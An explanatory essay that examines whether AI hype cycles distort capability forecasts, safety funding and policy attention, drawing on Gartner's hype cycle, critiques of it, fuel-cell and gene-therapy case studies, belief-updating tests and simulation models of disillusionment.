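# Do AI hype cycles distort safety attention, safety funding and capability forecasts?

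## What a hype cycle is and how it could distort judgement

Hype is public claims or expectations that exceed what a technology can do at the time. In the hype cycle, a model the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995, expectations rise to a peak, collapse when products disappoint, and then recover to a stable level. Many people describe AI as moving through such cycles, from enthusiasm for "expert systems" in the 1980s to chatbots in the 2020s. If they are right, some of what people believe about AI at any time reflects the current mood more than the systems' abilities. The question is how much these swings distort forecasts of AI's future abilities, policy attention to AI safety, and safety funding, meaning the money that donors, governments and companies spend on making AI systems safe or studying their risks.

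The answer matters most to people who have to make commitments years ahead. When a foundation funds research on AI risks, the results arrive long after the mood in which the grant was made has passed. If it gives freely at peaks and withdraws in slumps, it will fund hurried projects and then drop people halfway through good ones. An official drafting a law has a similar problem, since the mood around AI may change before the bill comes to a vote. Both rely on forecasters, who are not much use if their probabilities follow the headlines.

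*A model for picking technology winners?* (Davidson, 2009) reviews a book by two Gartner analysts that describes four timing mistakes companies make with new technology: adopting too early, giving up too soon, adopting too late and hanging on too long. The book compares two British supermarkets. Safeway took up loyalty cards early, made little use of the data and dropped the scheme, and a smaller competitor later bought the company. Tesco kept its cards, used the data to change its prices and stock, and grew into the world's third-largest retailer. This single comparison is weak evidence, particularly since Safeway's trouble may have come from how it used the cards rather than when it dropped them. But the four mistakes apply to safety budgets almost unchanged.

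### Gartner's model

The idea of a hype cycle is slightly older than the name. In *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, Fosdick (1992) drew separate curves for a business technology's usefulness and publicity, and proposed measuring publicity by counting things like trade-press articles and conferences. In his examples, publicity came before usefulness. The database system DB2 got most of its press between 1983 and 1985, became usable in 1987 and dominated its market by 1990, when the press had already turned to other subjects. Fosdick admitted that he could not verify the curves quantitatively.

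Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, noticed a similar pattern in 1995. Her colleague Mark Raskino explains in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* that interest in a new technology would rise and then fall, often until the technology disappeared from view, and that the technology would start to reappear a year or two later. The 1995 chart had "wireless communications" and the "information superhighway" near the top of the curve, with virtual reality and video conferencing on their way down, according to Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022).

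Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe five stages and the signs of each:

1. *Technology trigger.* A breakthrough, demonstration or press release draws publicity. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist.
2. *Peak of inflated expectations.* The press speculates about the technology's effects on business and society, and start-ups crowd in. The first products are expensive or hard to use, and most companies watch without buying.
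3. *Trough of disillusionment.* Early trials fail in public, the press turns hostile and then loses interest, and suppliers merge or close. Fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted the technology. Trials continue, and the surviving suppliers improve their products.
4. *Slope of enlightenment.* Second- and third-generation products appear, and a wider range of companies learns what the technology is good for.
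5. *Plateau of productivity.* Mainstream adoption begins, typically once about 30% of the target audience has the technology.

The curve comes from adding two others together. Raskino describes one as "a wave of social excitement", which has the shape of a bell. The other is S-shaped and stands for the technology's maturity and use, which grow slowly, then quickly, then level off. If $B(t)$ is the excitement at time $t$ and $S(t)$ is the maturity, the hype curve is

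$$H(t) = B(t) + S(t).$$

The curve's early peak comes from the excitement, $B$, which is highest while $S$ is still close to zero. The trough begins where $B$ falls faster than $S$ rises. Once the excitement has gone, $S$ alone makes up the slope and the plateau. The technology never gets worse in this model, because $S$ keeps rising through the trough. A technology that matures fast enough can skip the trough. Linden and Fenn give the examples of instant messaging and text messaging, which companies adopted without much fanfare.

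The sum is only illustrative. CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* notes that Gartner provides no mathematical relationship between the two curves, and it is hard to say what unit excitement and maturity could share. Gartner also labelled the vertical axis "visibility" until 2009 and "expectations" afterwards, reasoning that a technology in the trough can still be highly visible through bad press. Gartner's analysts place a technology on the curve by looking at stock market activity, press citations and client enquiries, then agreeing on a position. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, object that the model is inconsistent about whether it measures expectation or visibility, and that neither measure generalises well across everyone with a stake in a technology.

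The timing is also loose. Linden and Fenn allow two to four years for fast technologies, five to eight for normal ones and one or two decades for slow ones. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) gives three to five years as common, while Raskino gives ten to thirty. Such a wide range makes it hard to tell a slow recovery from a failure, and Raskino says that only about 40% of the innovations Gartner tracks ever reach the plateau. Linden and Fenn class AI as a "phoenix" technology, one that moves repeatedly between enthusiasm and disillusionment.

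### Four things that talk of hype runs together

Someone who says AI is in a slump may mean that people expect less of it, that investors are putting in less money, that the press has lost interest, or that the systems have stopped improving. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Expectations are beliefs about the future. Researchers can measure them with surveys, or with forecasts that give a date and a probability and so can be scored later. Shi and Herniman distinguish expectations from perceptions, which people form from what they have already encountered. A customer who dislikes this year's chatbot has a poor perception of it but may still have high expectations for the next one. Researchers can track money through investment totals, company accounts and grant records. They can still measure attention with Fosdick's method of counting articles and conferences, and can now count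 web searches too.

Measured capability is what AI systems can do according to repeated tests, regardless of what people say about them. Repeating the same test on successive models shows whether they are improving, which is hard to tell from a single score. One such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Adoption is distinct from capability because it also depends on prices, staff and habits.

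Expectations of AI can be low while spending on it rises. In January, Gartner (2026) put AI in the trough of disillusionment for the whole of 2026 and predicted that worldwide spending on AI would rise 44% that year, to $2.52 trillion. John-David Lovelock, the Gartner analyst behind the forecast, said that expectations "won't get lower than they are this year", as CFO Dive reported. Both can be true because more than half of the predicted spending was on infrastructure that technology companies were building for the future, while the disappointment was among businesses that had bought AI and seen little return. In October, Gartner (2026) presented its latest AI hype cycle and found that investment was still strong, and that worries about generative AI had shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves. So a trough on Gartner's chart is not,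 by itself, evidence that capability has stalled.

### When a change of mind is a distortion

A distortion is a gap, caused by a swing in mood, between a belief or budget and what the evidence supported at the time. The standard is the evidence then available, not the outcome, because a forecaster who gave 70% to something that never happened may have been reasonable. If a foundation halves its AI grants because its main donor has died, the cut is not a distortion, since mood did not cause it. A sudden change of mind is also not a distortion if new evidence warranted it.

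Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that, by the end of next year, AI systems will reliably finish software jobs that take a skilled person a week. A leading company then launches a model. The live demonstration fails and users complain that they preferred the old model's tone, but its scores on the usual tests match the earlier trend. A failed demonstration is nearly as likely if progress stays on course as if it slows. If it is 1.05 times as likely when progress slows, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, lowers the forecast only from 60% to 59%, so a drop to 40% would be unwarranted.

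The case would be different if the new model had taken far more computing power to train than its predecessor and done no better on long tasks. If that result is twice as likely in the slower world, Bayes' rule gives 43%, so a drop to about 40% is roughly right. Real launches, such as OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, tend to mix the two kinds of news. The complaints about tone may also be good evidence about something else, such as the company's sales.

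This procedure depends on how likely each piece of evidence was, and people disagree about that. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a test that avoids the disagreement. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability that someone gives at time $t$ to a yes-or-no event. Their uncertainty is $\pi_t(1-\pi_t)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. Their movement is the sum of the squared changes in that probability, $\sum_t(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2$. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people should on average change their minds only as much as they learn.

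For example, the belief that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads starts at 1/4, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to zero and stays there, a total movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the belief rises to 1/2 and then goes to zero or one, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

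A mood-driven forecaster would fail this test by repeatedly changing a forecast and then changing it back. Someone who falls from 50% to 30% after a bad launch and returns to 50% after a good one has a movement of 0.08 but is exactly as uncertain as before. One such round trip doesn't show irrationality, since evidence does sometimes point one way and then the other. For a person who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's simulations suggest that movement has to pass about 1.31 before rational updating becomes implausible at the usual 95% level, which would take seventeen of these round trips. The test therefore needs many forecasters and many questions, because it can rarely show that one forecaster was irrational on one question.

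Augenblick and Rabin studied over three thousand forecasters who answered nearly 300 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Prices for sports events on Betfair, a large betting market, showed almost no excess movement once the economists had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. It is therefore reasonable to look for overreaction by individual forecasters in AI, but excess movement alone does not show that mood is the cause. It also occurs when people give too little weight to what they knew before the latest news.

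The test has two further limits. First, it needs probabilities, so it does not work on someone who reports only an expected value, such as an expected year for the arrival of human-level AI. Some pattern of evidence would make any sequence of such values likely, however erratic. Second, a steady slide in one direction does not prove bias, as *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) argues. The probability that something will happen by a deadline will usually fall slowly as uneventful days pass, because a small chance of a large rise balances the many small falls.

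Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If people judge AI the same way, they will overreact to a botched demonstration and underreact to a long run of test results. None of the evidence concerned AI, so this is a guess, but it can be tested.

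Budgets need a rougher test, because a budget is not a probability. The test is whether the same evidence would have led to a different sum in a different mood. Nobody can observe that directly, but an investigator can look for budgets that change after a swing in expectations or attention while measured capability continues on the same trend. The investigator can then try to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as the timing of grant rounds or a shortage of good applicants.

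### Two rival claims about concern

People who worry that hype distorts judgement about AI risk disagree about the direction. One view, the inflation claim, is that hype makes people more concerned than the evidence warrants. Companies and journalists exaggerate what AI systems can do, and some of their audience believes them. Systems that seem nearly all-powerful seem dangerous as well as valuable, and the resulting concern leads to grants and proposed laws. On this view, any concern that fades with the hype was excessive.

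Joe Carlsmith, in an essay written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, describes part of this pattern. A new model comes out and impresses people, and many who had not worried about AI risk become much more worried. In his view, this change makes sense if the progress surprised them. If they saw it coming, they should have been worried already, and their feelings have only caught up with what they already had reason to believe. He adds that people who fully expect the next model to frighten them should be more frightened now. By the laws of probability, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% should think it at most 50% likely that they will ever raise that estimate to 2%.

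The deflation claim is that disillusionment wrongly lowers concern. On this view, when a product fails, people decide that AI as a whole has stalled, and its dangers seem less pressing. Funders and legislators turn to other issues while the systems keep improving. Linden and Fenn make a similar point about purchasing when they advise companies not to ignore a technology just because it has fallen short of early hopes.

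The inflation and deflation claims could both be true at different times. A rise and fall in concern does not by itself show which level was mistaken. Concern that rises with publicity while test results stay flat would support the inflation claim, and concern that falls after a disappointment while test results keep rising would support the deflation claim. Or concern about AI risk may follow the mood only weakly, in which case both claims are wrong.

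## Whether technologies really follow the hype cycle

The hype cycle predicts that expectations for a technology will peak, fall and then recover. The predicted recovery matters most to people making decisions in a slump, because it implies that the slump is temporary. An investor who trusts the prediction will hold on to a company through the slump, and a foundation that trusts it will keep paying for research on the technology's risks. If most technologies that fall never recover, the curve is not a reason for either of them to wait.

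### Following technologies from chart to chart

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases, where the pattern should be easiest to find if it is real. They found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports, which led them to consider other ways of describing hype.

Studies that report hype cycles call for some caution, because scholars writing about hype are likely to pick technologies they remember as overhyped. Shi and Herniman complain that most research on the subject has only tried to confirm that hype cycles exist. A random sample of technologies would presumably fit the curve less often.

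Steinert and Leifer (2010) had already criticised Gartner's method more bluntly in *Scrutinizing Gartner´s hype cycle approach*. They went through Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these, tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it, they also measured public interest by counting news articles and web searches. After comparing the results with Gartner's procedure, they wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach". They wanted Gartner to adopt an explicit equation so its analysts could calculate a technology's position from data instead of agreeing on one.

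Gartner's best-known chart covers emerging technologies of all kinds. In 2016 Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, looked for a retrospective of these charts and, finding none, wrote one. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, the introduction to the review by his firm, Icon Ventures, says Gartner's predictions had not held up that well. Mullany reviewed every chart from 2000 to 2016 and came to believe that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle".

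The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, fared very differently. Mullany writes that object-oriented programming, a way of organising code, became so common that nobody remarks on it any more, while "emergent computing" disappeared. Speech recognition seemed almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature. Mullany also found that many technologies died, others progressed without attracting attention, and some major ones were already becoming mainstream before anyone noticed them. His review is one investor's essay and depends on his own judgement of when a technology had arrived, but his conclusion is consistent with the problems that Dedehayir and Steinert found.

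The Economist extended Mullany's work in 2024. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. Together these figures imply another one. Let $f$ be the share of all technologies that fall into a trough. If four in ten of them recover, and the recovered ones make up a fifth of the total, then

$$0.4f = 0.2, \quad \text{so} \quad f = 0.5.$$

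So out of ten technologies, roughly two complete the cycle, three rise and fall without recovering, and five never have a trough, because they spread steadily or never attracted much excitement. This is compatible with Raskino's remark that about 40% of the innovations Gartner tracks reach the plateau, since some of them could have got there without a trough. These rough numbers suggest that a technology in the trough is somewhat more likely to stay down than to recover.

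### Internet telephony, gene therapy and superconductors

Averages like these hide how much individual paths differ. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) examined telephone calls over the internet, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. It concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot" and that no existing theory could explain why.

The three technologies faced very different obstacles. Internet telephony ran on existing networks, and a customer could try it for the price of a headset. Gene therapy, which treats disease by adding or changing genes, had to go through years of clinical trials. An eighteen-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in one of them in 1999, and American regulators did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. High-temperature superconductors carry electricity without resistance at temperatures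 that are very cold but much easier to reach than those earlier superconductors needed. After their discovery in 1986, people talked of loss-free power lines and levitating trains. But the materials are brittle ceramics that are hard to make into wire, and their uses are still specialised.

Van Lente and colleagues argue that how well a field copes with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. A doctor can lose faith in one trial but still believe in gene therapy. Even someone who has given up on gene therapy can expect medicine to cure inherited disease one day, which is a reason to keep funding some kind of research. This explanation seems right, but three cases can't establish which features of a technology produce which pattern.

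One such feature may be the need for new infrastructure. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compares hybrid cars, which use ordinary petrol stations, with fuel-cell cars, which need new hydrogen stations. Nobody will build the stations without expecting the cars, or buy the cars without expecting the stations, so the companies involved have a strong incentive to raise expectations. On this account, a high peak can result from a coordination problem as much as from gullibility.

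Internet telephony also shows that a technology's place on the hype cycle depends heavily on whose expectations are measured. Fenn (2002), writing for business buyers in *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle*, listed it among the "long-time trough residents" that were finally recovering as companies put it to use. Skype, which introduced many consumers to internet calls, launched only the following year, and eBay agreed to buy it for $2.6 billion in 2005. A researcher measuring public excitement would probably have found it rising when Gartner thought the peak was long past.

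### Fuel cells after the peak

The fullest evidence of what happens after a peak comes from fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen or natural gas without burning it. Ruef and Markard (2005) studied stationary fuel cells, which were meant to heat and power buildings. They counted articles on fuel cells in German-language national newspapers from 1994 to 2004, analysed what the press predicted, and counted the days of specialist fuel-cell conferences.

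Press coverage of fuel cells was sparse until 1997, peaked in 2001 and then collapsed. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung ran 120 articles on fuel cells in 2001, compared with 170 on the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in 1997. In October 2001 a German engineering weekly announced that the fuel cell was conquering the boiler room faster than expected. Some manufacturers had already missed launches forecast for that year, but newspapers did not hold this against them and kept reporting that success was close.

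From 2002 the forecasts became vaguer, and nobody expected a launch before 2010. The evidence supported this part of the fall, so any distortion lay in the earlier belief that such a product was about to take over the market. According to press reports in 2003, the units lasted about two years, compared with twenty for an ordinary boiler, and cost €20,000 to €50,000 per kilowatt. The head of Vaillant, one of the manufacturers, thought they would have to cost about €1,000 to compete.

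But the press remained optimistic about fuel cells in the long run, and work on them continued. Conference days peaked in 2002, a year after newspaper coverage, then fell only moderately and settled at a high level. Ruef and Markard think the delay may be due to planning, since a conference can take up to two years to prepare. To explain why the number stayed high, they point to projects that were still running and to the surviving belief that fuel cells would matter eventually. Several European boiler makers had entered the field around 2000. Before then, only Sulzer Hexis and Vaillant had been working in it. After 2002, as newspaper coverage declined, governments and companies in Germany started many new programmes and networks, until almost every German state had its own funding scheme for hydrogen and fuel cells.

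Ruef and Markard suspect that the hype set off much of the investment, and that projects then continued because sponsors rarely make basic changes halfway through. This persistence was not necessarily wise. Some specialists worried that confidence in fuel cells was drawing resources away from other equipment that produced heat and power about as efficiently. In October 2005, just before the article appeared, news came that Sulzer Hexis would close and dismiss its staff. The study had only three years of data after the peak, so the reaction to the hype's decline may have been delayed rather than absent.

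Later research on hydrogen supports that worry. Bakker and Budde report in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes* that, after ten years of hype, the field struggled to raise research money, especially from private sources. Its members felt that their own earlier overpromising had caused this. In *Technological hype and disappointment*, Bakker and Budde add that the damage was greatest where high hopes had not yet led to stable institutions and long-term commitments. Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, likewise found that organisations differed in how sensitive they were to changing expectations.

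These findings are compatible if the effect of a slump depends largely on when the money was promised. A laboratory in the second year of a five-year programme may be barely affected by a slump that stops a start-up from raising its next round of investment. Shortly after a peak, new commitments might therefore fall sharply while total spending changes little.

### Why the curve is easy to find

Many people see full hype cycles, even if such cycles are uncommon, partly because the pattern is very loose. It requires only a rise, a later fall and a still later rise. Suppose that press coverage of a technology has nothing to do with hype, and that a coin toss decides whether the number of articles rises or falls each year. Ten years of counts contain nine changes, so there are $2^9 = 512$ equally likely histories. A history lacks the pattern only if it has no rises or if all its rises come in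 one unbroken run. There is one history of the first kind and there are 45 of the second, so the other 466, or 91%, have the pattern. Even if the rise, fall and rise must come in consecutive years, 61% of the histories have it.

Most researchers would want to see a large fall and a lasting recovery, which chance produces much less often than small or brief ones. But Gartner's model does not specify how large the fall must be or how long the recovery must last, so each researcher has to decide, often after seeing the data. The model can also be made to fit most awkward cases. A technology that has not recovered may still be in a long trough, and one that falls a second time can go into Linden and Fenn's "phoenix" category.

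In a master's thesis, *Hype cycle detection for certain waste management technologies*, Rantanen (2016) looked for the hype cycle among technologies that are not famous for their hype. Rantanen collected press articles on 16 waste-management technologies and concepts in the United States, Germany and Brazil, going back to the earliest available. The database held too few Brazilian articles to show a trend. Press coverage of two of the 16 closely resembled the hype cycle in the United States, and coverage of two different ones did so in Germany. Three more might have been approaching a peak.

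So none of the 16 closely followed the curve in both countries. Differences in national waste policy could explain some of this, and a few of the search terms, such as "sustainable business", aren't really technologies. But if the curve described how a technology matures, it would probably appear in more than one country at a time. Four matches among about thirty national histories is not many, given that a bumpy line can easily resemble the curve by chance.

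The vertical axis gives researchers even more freedom, because Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) gives it no unit. Researchers have to choose something to count, and Shi and Herniman list patents, media coverage and web searches among their choices. Each can give a different curve. A researcher who judged fuel cells by newspaper articles would have put them deep in the trough in 2004, while one who judged them by conferences would have seen a small dip from a high level. Article counts do not separate praise from complaint, and Ruef and Markard also warn that coverage may fall simply because the media have a limited attention span, in which case the curve would drop even if nobody had changed their mind.

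Gartner's charts are also not a representative sample of technologies, because the analysts choose entries that they think will interest their clients. They have admitted to underrating the smartphone, and now use that mistake as a warning to new colleagues. The charts may also omit technologies that spread quietly or fail before many people hear of them. Any estimate based on the charts therefore describes technologies that already attracted some attention, and probably overstates how common hype is among new technologies in general.

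The way Gartner updates the charts also protects the curve from contrary evidence. Its analysts customarily do not move a technology backwards, because that would amount to admitting a mistake, though they have made exceptions, including two entries on the AI chart in 2024. When they follow this custom, a technology can only advance, stay in place or disappear from the chart, none of which contradicts the order of the stages. Analysts have also described a three-year limit on how long an entry may stay, which makes room for new ones. Gartner says the cycle often takes three to five years, so under such a limit many technologies would leave a chart before they could reach the plateau.

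This problem affects the critics too. When a technology disappears from Gartner's chart, it may have failed, it may have succeeded so thoroughly that Gartner no longer considers it emerging, or the analysts may have needed the space. Counting every disappearance as a failure will overstate the number of unfinished cycles. The general finding that only a minority of technologies complete the cycle is therefore safer to rely on than the exact share.

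The hype cycle also seems convincing because of how people remember technologies. Mullany compares it to the hero's journey, the standard plot in which a hero sets out, suffers and finally triumphs. People tend to recall that the technologies they use today were overhyped at first and later proved themselves, but they don't think of the ones that disappeared. This survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted, makes recovery look much more common than it is.

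### What survives of the model

The evidence is much stronger for the more modest claim that new technologies often attract inflated expectations and then disappoint people. On The Economist's figures, about half of technologies fall into a trough. Shi and Herniman describe a study by Alkemade and Suurs, who analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of hype in all three technologies they followed. German newspaper coverage of wind power, solar power and biogas also went through hype and disillusionment between 1992 and 2017, and wind and solar went on to supply a large share of the country's electricity.

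There are also ordinary reasons to expect a rise and a fall. Developers of a new technology need money before they have a working product, so they describe its future as attractively as they can. Ruef and Markard note that organisations with doubts may join in because others have, which makes the promises look better supported than they are. These promises usually come with dates, and when the dates pass, people revise their views together. A recovery is less certain because it depends on whether the technology can eventually do something useful at a price people will pay.

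In fairness, Gartner never promised that every technology would recover. It acknowledges that "some fall off along the way", though most may do so. Its advice not to buy or give up on a technology just because others do holds even if technologies don't follow the full curve. Dedehayir and Steinert similarly suggest looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop, without assuming that one must follow another.

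Gartner's placement of AI in the trough for 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what happens next. Taken alone, The Economist's estimate would give AI about a 40% chance of recovering, but it comes from a mix of technologies, many of which never worked properly or never found buyers. It is more relevant whether AI recovered from its own earlier slumps, including the "AI winters", when funding and interest fell. Repeated tests of what current systems can do are even more relevant.

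## How expectations can fall while a technology improves

Gartner's model adds a curve for excitement to one for maturity, but it doesn't explain why excitement collapses or whether either curve affects the other. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), a paper on an earlier wave of AI, notes that researchers have only sketched how the two curves interact. In one plausible account, an impressive demonstration sets off a chain of events that ends with people expecting too little. Ordinary incentives could produce this result without anyone being foolish or dishonest.

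### From demonstration to overcorrection

A company stages a demonstration to attract customers, staff and investors, so it picks tasks its system does well. The audience has to guess how well the system does other tasks, and people usually make such guesses about other people. Someone who can draft a good contract can almost certainly count its pages, but the same guess about software is often wrong. The company has little reason to correct it, and has a reason to hurry if high expectations will be brief. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes companies and investors who promote hype to profit from such a period.

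In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how this happened with chatbots, using six chatbots' websites, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. ChatGPT's opening page displayed the invitation "Ask me anything!", although the first version couldn't look anything up and often invented facts. About three months earlier, Meta had released BlenderBot, a chatbot with similar faults, and it flopped. Bareis thinks ChatGPT's first impression was crucial to its success. That can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT gained 100 million users by February 2023, and they could see for themselves what it did.

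After a successful demonstration, competitors announce similar products, partly because a company that stays quiet seems to have fallen behind. Journalists then have a race to write about. In Tech Policy Press' discussion *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, one speaker describes a reporter who sees Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, make a very big claim and wants readers to click on the article. Such a reporter can spread the claim without believing it. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026) also identifies causes that no single reporter controls, including newsroom norms, the algorithms that distribute news and the status of technical experts.

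Journalists can add their own exaggerations. Bareis found that the image of a battle between technology companies came more from the New York Times than from the companies' chief executives. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him. Bareis's analysis is one researcher's reading of selected articles from one newspaper, so it is better evidence of how journalists framed chatbots than of what readers came to believe. Bareis also treats warnings of human extinction as part of the hype because they drew more attention to chatbots. But warnings that attract attention can still be justified, and it isn't possible to tell whether these are by studying rhetoric.

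Repeated coverage can raise expectations even when every article is accurate. Ten articles about the same demonstration contain little more evidence than one, but a reader who sees all ten may treat them as ten separate reasons to be impressed. Rising expectations then contribute to further increases.

Investment adds to this. *What's Behind Technological Hype* (Funk, 2019) draws on the economist Robert Shiller's account of booms, in which each rise in prices encourages the next. Someone who sees a start-up's value double may conclude, sometimes reasonably, that earlier investors had good information. *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models rational investors who don't know how good a new technology is and learn partly by watching one another. In their model, a boom and bust can follow if the technology is unproductive and the investors' first information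 was too favourable. Professional investors also have another reason to follow the crowd, because clients more easily forgive a loss that everyone suffered than a missed boom.

Industry analysts, who advise companies on what technology to buy, earn money from confusion about it. Pollock and Williams, who study innovation at the University of Edinburgh, suggest that hype has become a kind of infrastructure. Clients need advice most when claims are loud and contradictory, so an analyst can sell one report on how to join a boom and another on how to survive the slump, without favouring either.

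Then customers start to use the products. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) discusses the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. It argues that early forecasters overlook economic frictions, such as how customers' organisations work and the conflicting interests of the firms involved, but are usually not naive about the technology itself. These frictions delay the benefits, and a customer who has paid for a year of software and seen no benefit may well call it a failure.

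Customers also judge a product against what they expected, so an improved product can disappoint them more than its predecessor did. Suppose a system can handle 30% of a company's customer enquiries, and the manager expected 30%. A year later it can handle 45%, but the manager has budgeted for 80% after reading the news. The system has improved, but the company now lacks the staff to handle 35% of its enquiries.

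Once disappointments become common, incentives shift from making large claims about a technology to dismissing it. Critics whom editors ignored during the boom can now get published. A manager who bought the wrong product would rather blame the technology than their own decision. Investors who lost money want an explanation, and reporters can offer greed as one. Few people gain by saying that a system has improved moderately but still can't do what its makers promised. Bareis adds that someone always profits from hype, even as it wanes. Critics can also spread hype while it is growing, because criticising a product means talking about it.

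The dotcom crash followed this pattern. According to Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, investors realised that many internet companies were not profitable enough, just as higher American interest rates made risky investments less attractive. By late 2002, the Nasdaq share index had lost 78% of its value, and the media that had celebrated the boom were reporting on failure and fraud. Much of this reversal was deserved, since many of the companies had no workable business. It became an overcorrection only when people concluded that selling things over the internet had no future.

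People also tend to relabel earlier optimism as hype after it disappoints. *The role of expectations, hype and ethics in neuroimaging and neuromodulation futures* observes that expectations and hype often differ only in framing. A critic who correctly predicted that a product would disappoint may still have no special insight into what the technology will do in ten years.

### Three models of disillusionment

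This account sounds reasonable, but it could still be wrong. A mathematical model can at least show whether the incentives and delays would produce a peak and a fall in expectations.

*Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2019) shows how delay alone can make expectations collapse. Its model has a public pool of "information tokens", each representing a piece of information about a new technology, such as a favourable review. The number of tokens represents collective expectations. Every token starts out positive. Experts take tokens out one at a time, oldest first. If a token has waited less than a fixed time $T$, it is still positive, and the expert puts it back as if it were new. If it has waited longer, it has become negative, and the expert throws it away. The wait represents the time people need to discover the technology's flaws.

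At first the pool is nearly empty, and experts reach every token before it can turn sceptical. No tokens leave the pool, and expectations rise. As the pool fills, the waits get longer until they exceed $T$, and tokens start to turn sceptical. These still count towards expectations until an expert reaches them, so the total keeps rising for a while. Expectations collapse when the experts reach a long run of sceptical tokens.

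If new tokens arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and the experts read them at a faster rate $\mu$, expectations rise at the rate $\lambda$ and later fall at the rate $\mu-\lambda$. Hashemi and colleagues give the size of the fall as

$$\Delta = T\mu,$$

which means that the fall lasts $T\mu/(\mu-\lambda)$. Suppose that 20 tokens arrive each month, experts read 30, and flaws take six months to emerge. The pool reaches the critical size of 180 tokens after nine months. It grows for another six, while the first sceptical tokens wait their turn, and peaks at 300. It then loses 180 tokens over the next 18 months. If flaws took twelve months to emerge, the peak and the fall would both be twice as large.

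Hashemi and colleagues deliberately leave technical maturity out of their model and study only the social half of Gartner's curve. The model therefore produces a peak and a trough but no lasting recovery. If it kept running, the pool would fill and empty indefinitely.

They also calculate how quickly an investor could detect the peak from noisy data. A sensitive alarm goes off early but is often wrong. Once false alarms are rare, each further tenfold reduction in them adds about the same delay. So even an investor who knew how the model worked would have to choose between calling the peak late and sometimes calling it when it hadn't happened.

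*Modeling Hype* (Lopez and Keith, 2026) models the technology itself as well as people's expectations of it. It uses system dynamics, a method for simulating things that affect one another through feedback and delays. In the model, people adjust their expectations to the performance they perceive, while the media and social signals amplify the changes. Expectations influence how many people adopt the technology, and adoption influences how much companies reinvest in it. Reinvestment improves the technology, but by less and less as performance approaches a limit.

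In Lopez and Keith's preliminary simulations, expectations rise too far, adoption slows temporarily after performance disappoints, and a recovery follows as the technology improves. The depth and timing of the slump depend strongly on how responsive the media are, how slowly people adjust their expectations and how fast the technology improves with experience. The International System Dynamics Conference's *Conference Proceedings* (2026) include only an abstract of the work, and Lopez and Keith have not yet calibrated the model with evidence from industry.

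A fall in expectations can slow a technology's progress. If disappointed customers stop buying, companies have less to spend on improvements. Lower expectations may therefore help to hold a technology back even when they underestimate what it can already do. The size of this effect depends on who pays for the research. A company with large profits from other products can keep going through a slump that would close a start-up.

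In Lopez and Keith's account, the recovery comes from better technology, which is also how Gartner explains the slope of enlightenment. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) challenge that explanation in *Mirage of maturity* with a model in which social dynamics alone can produce the whole curve, including the recovery. If they are right, renewed interest doesn't prove that a technology has matured.

### What a simulation can show

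Researchers who build such models often cite Joshua Epstein's maxim "if you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence", quoted in *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026). On this view, a social scientist who wants to explain a pattern should be able to produce it from the behaviour of individuals. This is a good discipline, so someone who blames a slump on media amplification should be able to write down how the amplification works and check that a slump follows.

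But reproducing a pattern in a model shows only that a mechanism could cause it. Delayed criticism, media feedback and rational imitation can all produce a boom and bust, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which one caused it. The cause matters for whether people are right to give up on the technology. In Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's model, investors are right to leave because the bust comes when the technology is unproductive, but in Lopez and Keith's, people may be giving up on something that is about to work.

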